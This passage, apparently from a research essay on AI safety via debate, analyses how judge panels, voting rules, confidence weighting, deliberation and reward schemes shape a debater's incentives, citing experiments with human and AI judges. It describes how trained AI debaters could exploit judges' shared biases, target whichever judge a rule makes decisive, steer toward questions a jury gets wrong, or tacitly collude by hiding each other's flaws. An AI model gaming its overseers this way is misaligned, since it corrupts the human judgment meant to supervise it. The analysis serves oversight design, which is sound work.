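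On factual questions, the rule also requires the judge to reward a falsehood that is argued better than the truth, even when she knows the right answer. Training could then make debaters better at arguing without making their answers more accurate. And since AI models tend to argue better for the positions they would take if none were assigned, a judge who scored arguments fairly might still favor those positions.

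A narrower version would reward debaters only on standards that people with different values share. Judges would penalize false statements, contradictions and unanswered points instead of voting on the answer. Tailoring an argument to these standards would do little harm, because they would be the same for every judge. But two debaters could both get full marks while defending opposite answers, so somebody would still have to choose between the answers.

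Judges might also disagree about which points deserved an answer. Experimenters could check this by giving the same transcripts to supporters and opponents of legalisation. The standards would be shared in practice if both groups found the same faults. But if each group found more faults in the side it disagreed with, debaters could again tailor their arguments to whichever group was judging.

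## Panels of judges and the rules for combining their votes

In most of the examples so far, one judge decides each debate. Developers can appoint a panel instead, and Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested taking a majority vote. The rule for combining the votes determines which judges a debater has to persuade.

### Majority vote and unanimity

Take the earlier choice between a moderate argument, which wins half the time before any judge, and a divisive one, which wins 90% of the time before type 1 judges and 5% before type 2 judges. Now put two type 1 judges and one type 2 judge on a panel and let them vote independently. Under majority rule, the divisive argument wins if both type 1 judges accept it, or if one of them does and the type 2 judge agrees:

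0.9² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.82.

The moderate argument wins 50% of the time. The divisive argument won about 62% of the time with a single judge drawn from the same mix, so majority voting makes it more attractive. Larger panels strengthen this effect. With 101 judges drawn independently from a pool that is two thirds type 1, the divisive argument wins about 99% of the time.

If the debater needs all three votes, the divisive argument wins about 4% of the time (0.9² × 0.05) and the moderate one wins 12.5% of the time (0.5³). The debater now does better with the moderate argument, but most debates end in deadlock. The panel agrees on a winner in 25% of debates with the moderate argument and 5% with the divisive one.

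The incentive also depends on how a deadlock is scored. If it counts as a loss for the debater proposing a change, the opponent needs only one vote, so each group of judges has a veto. An existing ban on assisted dying would then survive as long as one group preferred it, however much it harmed everyone else. If a deadlock counts as a draw, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the moderate argument averages 0 and the divisive one about 0.03, so requiring unanimity slightly favours the divisive argument.

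Each rule also directs a debater's effort towards a different judge. Suppose three judges currently have a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of voting for the debater, and it can raise one of those chances by 10 percentage points. Its overall chance of winning rises by:

| Judge it persuades | Majority vote | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter (90%) | 5.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Undecided (50%) | 8.2 points | 0.9 points |
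| Hostile (10%) | 5.0 points | 4.5 points |

On a panel with one favorable, one undecided and one hostile judge, the undecided judge is the best target under majority rule, because the other two votes usually cancel out. Under unanimity, the best target is the hostile judge, unless she is more than five times as hard to persuade as the undecided one. A debater that knows who is on the panel can tailor its case to whichever judge the rule makes decisive.

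### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for panels comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose one of two answers is correct and each judge picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises as the (odd) number of judges grows, and approaches 1. For three judges it is

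p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is about 65% when p is 60%. If p is below one half, the effect reverses, and a large panel is almost certain to be wrong.

Secret ballots alone don't make judges' votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never influence one another still make correlated errors if they rely on the same evidence. In a debate, all the judges read the same transcript, which two debaters wrote to influence them.

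A later version of the theorem allows for this by letting the judges' accuracy vary with the circumstances. Suppose 80% of transcripts give each judge a 70% chance of being right, and the other 20% are misleading and give her only a 30% chance. A single judge is then right 62% of the time. A very large panel is right about 80% of the time, because it nearly always gets the helpful transcripts right and the misleading ones wrong. If debaters learned to make 60% of transcripts misleading, a single judge would be right 46% of the time and a very large panel only about 40%.

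AI judges often seem to make the same errors. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small language models that checked solutions to reasoning problems against reference answers. The study formed every possible three-model jury from the five best judges, each right about 89% of the time. If their errors had been independent, majority voting would have produced the right verdict about 97% of the time. Voting added only about 0.06 percentage points, so the models must have made most of their mistakes on the same solutions.

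*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used a six-member AI jury, partly because some candidate judges consistently favoured one side of the debate. In its trial on six sample debates, a panel was more reliable than a single model. However, the jury had two copies of each of three models, and copies of the same model probably share most of their leanings. Adding judges reduces chance errors, but Irving notes that where people are systematically wrong, the procedure has to find different questions to ask them.

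### Competence without an agreed answer

The theorem defines competence as the probability of choosing the correct answer, so it applies only to questions that have a correct answer independent of the vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard that a society has already settled is enough, even if no moral facts hold for everyone everywhere. For example, a panel could vote on whether a patient meets the conditions in an existing assisted dying law, and some judges could be better at this than others.

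Whether the law should exist is a harder question. If there is a moral truth about it, a competent judge is one who tends to find that truth, but we can't identify such judges from their votes. Suppose 60% of a pool votes yes. Their average competence is 60% if yes is right and 40% if no is right. The votes are the same either way, but the theorem implies that a large panel will probably reach the right answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second.

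Competence could instead mean agreement with what most people would conclude after reflection. This standard supplies the correct answer that the theorem needs, but it makes anyone with a considered minority view incompetent by definition. Competence could also mean that each judge votes as her own values require, in which case a larger panel gets no closer to a shared answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* similarly holds that when a debate answers a user's query, any ambiguity in the question has to be resolved using the particular judge's situation, goals and values.

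The difficulty also affects who should sit on a panel. The philosopher David Estlund argues that nobody can identify the more competent citizens beyond reasonable doubt, so people excluded from a decision could fairly object to being ruled by the others. Someone excluded from a panel for having the wrong moral view would have the same objection.

### The case for juries against judge hacking

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) concerns debates that break a claim into smaller ones. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and gives a theoretical argument that a diverse jury could reduce this risk.

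Suppose three judges are each wrong on a tenth of all questions, and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote is then wrong on only 2.8% of questions. If all three are wrong on the same tenth, the majority is still wrong on 10%. Voudouris, Witte and Akata warn that a jury with shared biases will preserve its errors however large it is.

Even the 2.8% may be too many, because a trained debater can steer towards the questions on which the jury fails. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore think it is crucial to study both average accuracy and the worst cases a debater can reach. They leave open how well judges' confidence matches their accuracy, how diverse a jury should be, whether its members should deliberate, and whether people and AI systems should serve together.

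The discussion so far treats the judges' disagreement as a sign of error. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists biased judgment and contested values as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. A panel can cancel out its members' unrelated biases, but if its members disagree about values, the voting rule has to favour some members' values over others'.

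### Weighting votes by confidence

A confidence-weighted vote adds up the judges' confidence in each answer instead of the number of judges who chose it. If two judges each support a debater with a confidence of 45 out of 100 and the third opposes it with a confidence of 95, the debater loses by 95 to 90. A debater can therefore gain by making its supporters more confident or the judges who oppose it less confident, even if nobody changes sides.

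On factual questions, a judge's confidence can be a sign of knowledge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the researchers discarded verdicts with confidence below 75%. This left 65% of the questions, and on those, human judges were right 94% of the time after a debate.

Carro and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to panels in the same study in which they found that individual judges were more accurate after a debate. Their experiments involved 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics. About half the participants began with a correct belief about the general topic, such as that scientists have achieved controlled nuclear fusion, and the rest with a mistaken one. Each then chose between a true and a false statement about a detail, such as that a particular fusion experiment had set an energy record or that it had never worked, and rated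 their confidence. They did this before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers then assembled 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and combined their answers. In half the groups, most members had started with the mistaken general belief.

| Correct group decisions | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
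| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Confidence-weighted, most members began with the correct belief | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| Confidence-weighted, most members began with the mistaken belief | 19.4% | 44.4% |

The overall improvements after the debate are statistically significant under both rules, with a net 14 of the 72 groups corrected under each. Weighting the votes contributed little, since weighted voting was more accurate than majority voting by only two groups (2.8 percentage points) both before and after the debate. Combining the votes made a larger difference than weighting them, as accuracy rose by about 19 points for groups and about 13 for individual members.

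The panel's membership mattered much more than the voting rule. Panels on which most judges had started with a mistaken belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate. A debater that knew the judges' beliefs and could choose its side might have exploited those beliefs, but these debaters did not know them and could not choose their sides.

When the judges were AI models, their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were correct. The researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 either correct or mistaken general beliefs in their instructions. The models were about 10 points more confident in answers that fitted the belief they were given, but only 3.5 points more confident in correct answers. Larger panels did not reliably improve accuracy. Going from three judges to seven raised accuracy from 53.8% to 56.3% with majority voting and from 55.3% to 62.1% with weighted voting,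 but neither increase was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

In a value dispute, confidence may reflect how firmly a judge holds her values. Counting confidence has some merit, because majority rule lets two nearly indifferent judges overrule a third who cares a great deal. But people can be certain about matters that hardly affect them, and a judge who knows that confidence counts has a reason to report 100 every time.

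The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda asks whether trainers should give less weight to choices a rater is unsure of, or to raters whose confidence is badly calibrated. It assumes that the quality of an AI system's output is knowable in principle. When a question has no agreed answer, trainers can still find out which choices a judge is unsure of, but they can't check her calibration.

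### Deliberation before voting

Judges can also discuss a debate before they vote. This could partly make up for debaters who both appeal only to a judge's concern for vulnerable patients, because a colleague who cares more about personal choice can raise the missing argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as a way for people to share their sources and perspectives, so diverse groups have the most to gain from it. Deliberation also makes their judgments more alike.

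In Carro and colleagues' experiment, discussion raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Small groups talked online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. When each person instead deliberated with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this could easily be due to chance.

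AI panels did better or worse depending on their make-up and on whether they had to agree:

| AI panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model, consensus required | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies of one model | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven diverse judges | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The figures for panels that had to reach consensus measure group decisions, and the others measure individual verdicts. Deliberation significantly improved the diverse seven-judge panels, though part of the gain only made up for a small drop during the debate. These panels mixed five AI models and gave the judges different demographic personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped.

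The uniform panels show why discussion can fail. In three-judge panels, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges in uniform panels also gave up correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, but that difference could be due to chance. In the diverse seven-judge panels, minority judges instead gave up wrong answers more often (27.8%) than correct ones (11.1%). Laddha and colleagues found that discussion lowered accuracy in every configuration they tried.

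Conformity can undo the protection that a unanimity rule gives a minority. The divisive argument starts with a two-to-one majority in about 78% of debates before the earlier panel of two type 1 judges and one type 2. If a lone dissenter gives way half the time, roughly as often as the AI judges who had to agree, the argument's chance of a unanimous win rises from 4% to about 43%, while the moderate argument's chance rises from 12.5% to only 31%. The divisive argument is the better choice whenever dissenters give way more than about 21% of the time. The debater can then aim to win over most of the panel and rely on those judges to persuade the rest.

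Every question in these experiments had a factual answer. Carro and colleagues explain that experiments on subjective questions could show whether a debate changes people's views, but not whether it improves their judgment. They plan a separate study with other measures, such as bias and fairness. If a panel that was split two to one on assisted dying becomes unanimous, the dissenter may have heard a good reason to change her mind or may have grown tired of disagreeing. A secret vote before the discussion would at least record her original position.

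### Reporting the division of votes

A panel can report how its judges voted instead of naming a winner. If it reports that two judges favoured legalisation and one opposed it, whoever uses the result can see the disagreement. When the judges vote on the parts of a claim, reporting each judge's answers would also show when the panel faces the discursive dilemma, in which its majorities contradict one another.

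A small panel gives only a rough picture of opinion in the wider population. If the population is evenly split, three randomly chosen judges will all agree a quarter of the time. A report of the panel's votes could also mislead if it treats a judge who wavered the same as one with a settled view.

Training still requires turning the judges' split into a reward. The simplest way is to set each debater's reward equal to its share of the votes. On average, each argument then receives the same reward as it would from a single judge drawn at random, about 0.62 for the divisive argument and 0.5 for the moderate one. This removes the extra advantage that majority rule gives the divisive argument, but not the advantage it already has with a single judge.

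Trainers could give each group of judges equal weight regardless of its size. The divisive argument would then earn (0.9 + 0.05) / 2, or 0.475, slightly less than the moderate one. More drastically, they could reward each debater according to its support in the group it persuades least. The moderate argument would still earn 0.5, but the divisive one would earn only 0.05. But the game would no longer be zero-sum. With the divisive argument, the opponent's weakest support is 10%, among type 1 judges, so the two debaters would earn 0.15 between them instead of 1. Both would gain from keeping the debate moderate, but they might also gain from staying silent about flaws in each other's arguments if exposing them would divide the judges.

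The debaters could instead forecast how the judges will split and be rewarded for accuracy. If they also argue the case, they have a reason to make the votes predictable. The divisive argument makes forecasting easier, since the best forecast of the three judges' vote share typically misses by about 16 percentage points with that argument and about 29 with the moderate one. Rewarding each debater only for forecasting better than its opponent would reduce this incentive, because predictable votes help both.

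If rewards depend on which groups the judges belong to, someone must decide which groups count and assign each judge to one. Reporting that type 1 judges voted one way and type 2 judges the other gives readers more information than reporting only a two-to-one result. But it also lets the debaters learn which arguments work on which judges, which hiding the judges' identities was meant to prevent.
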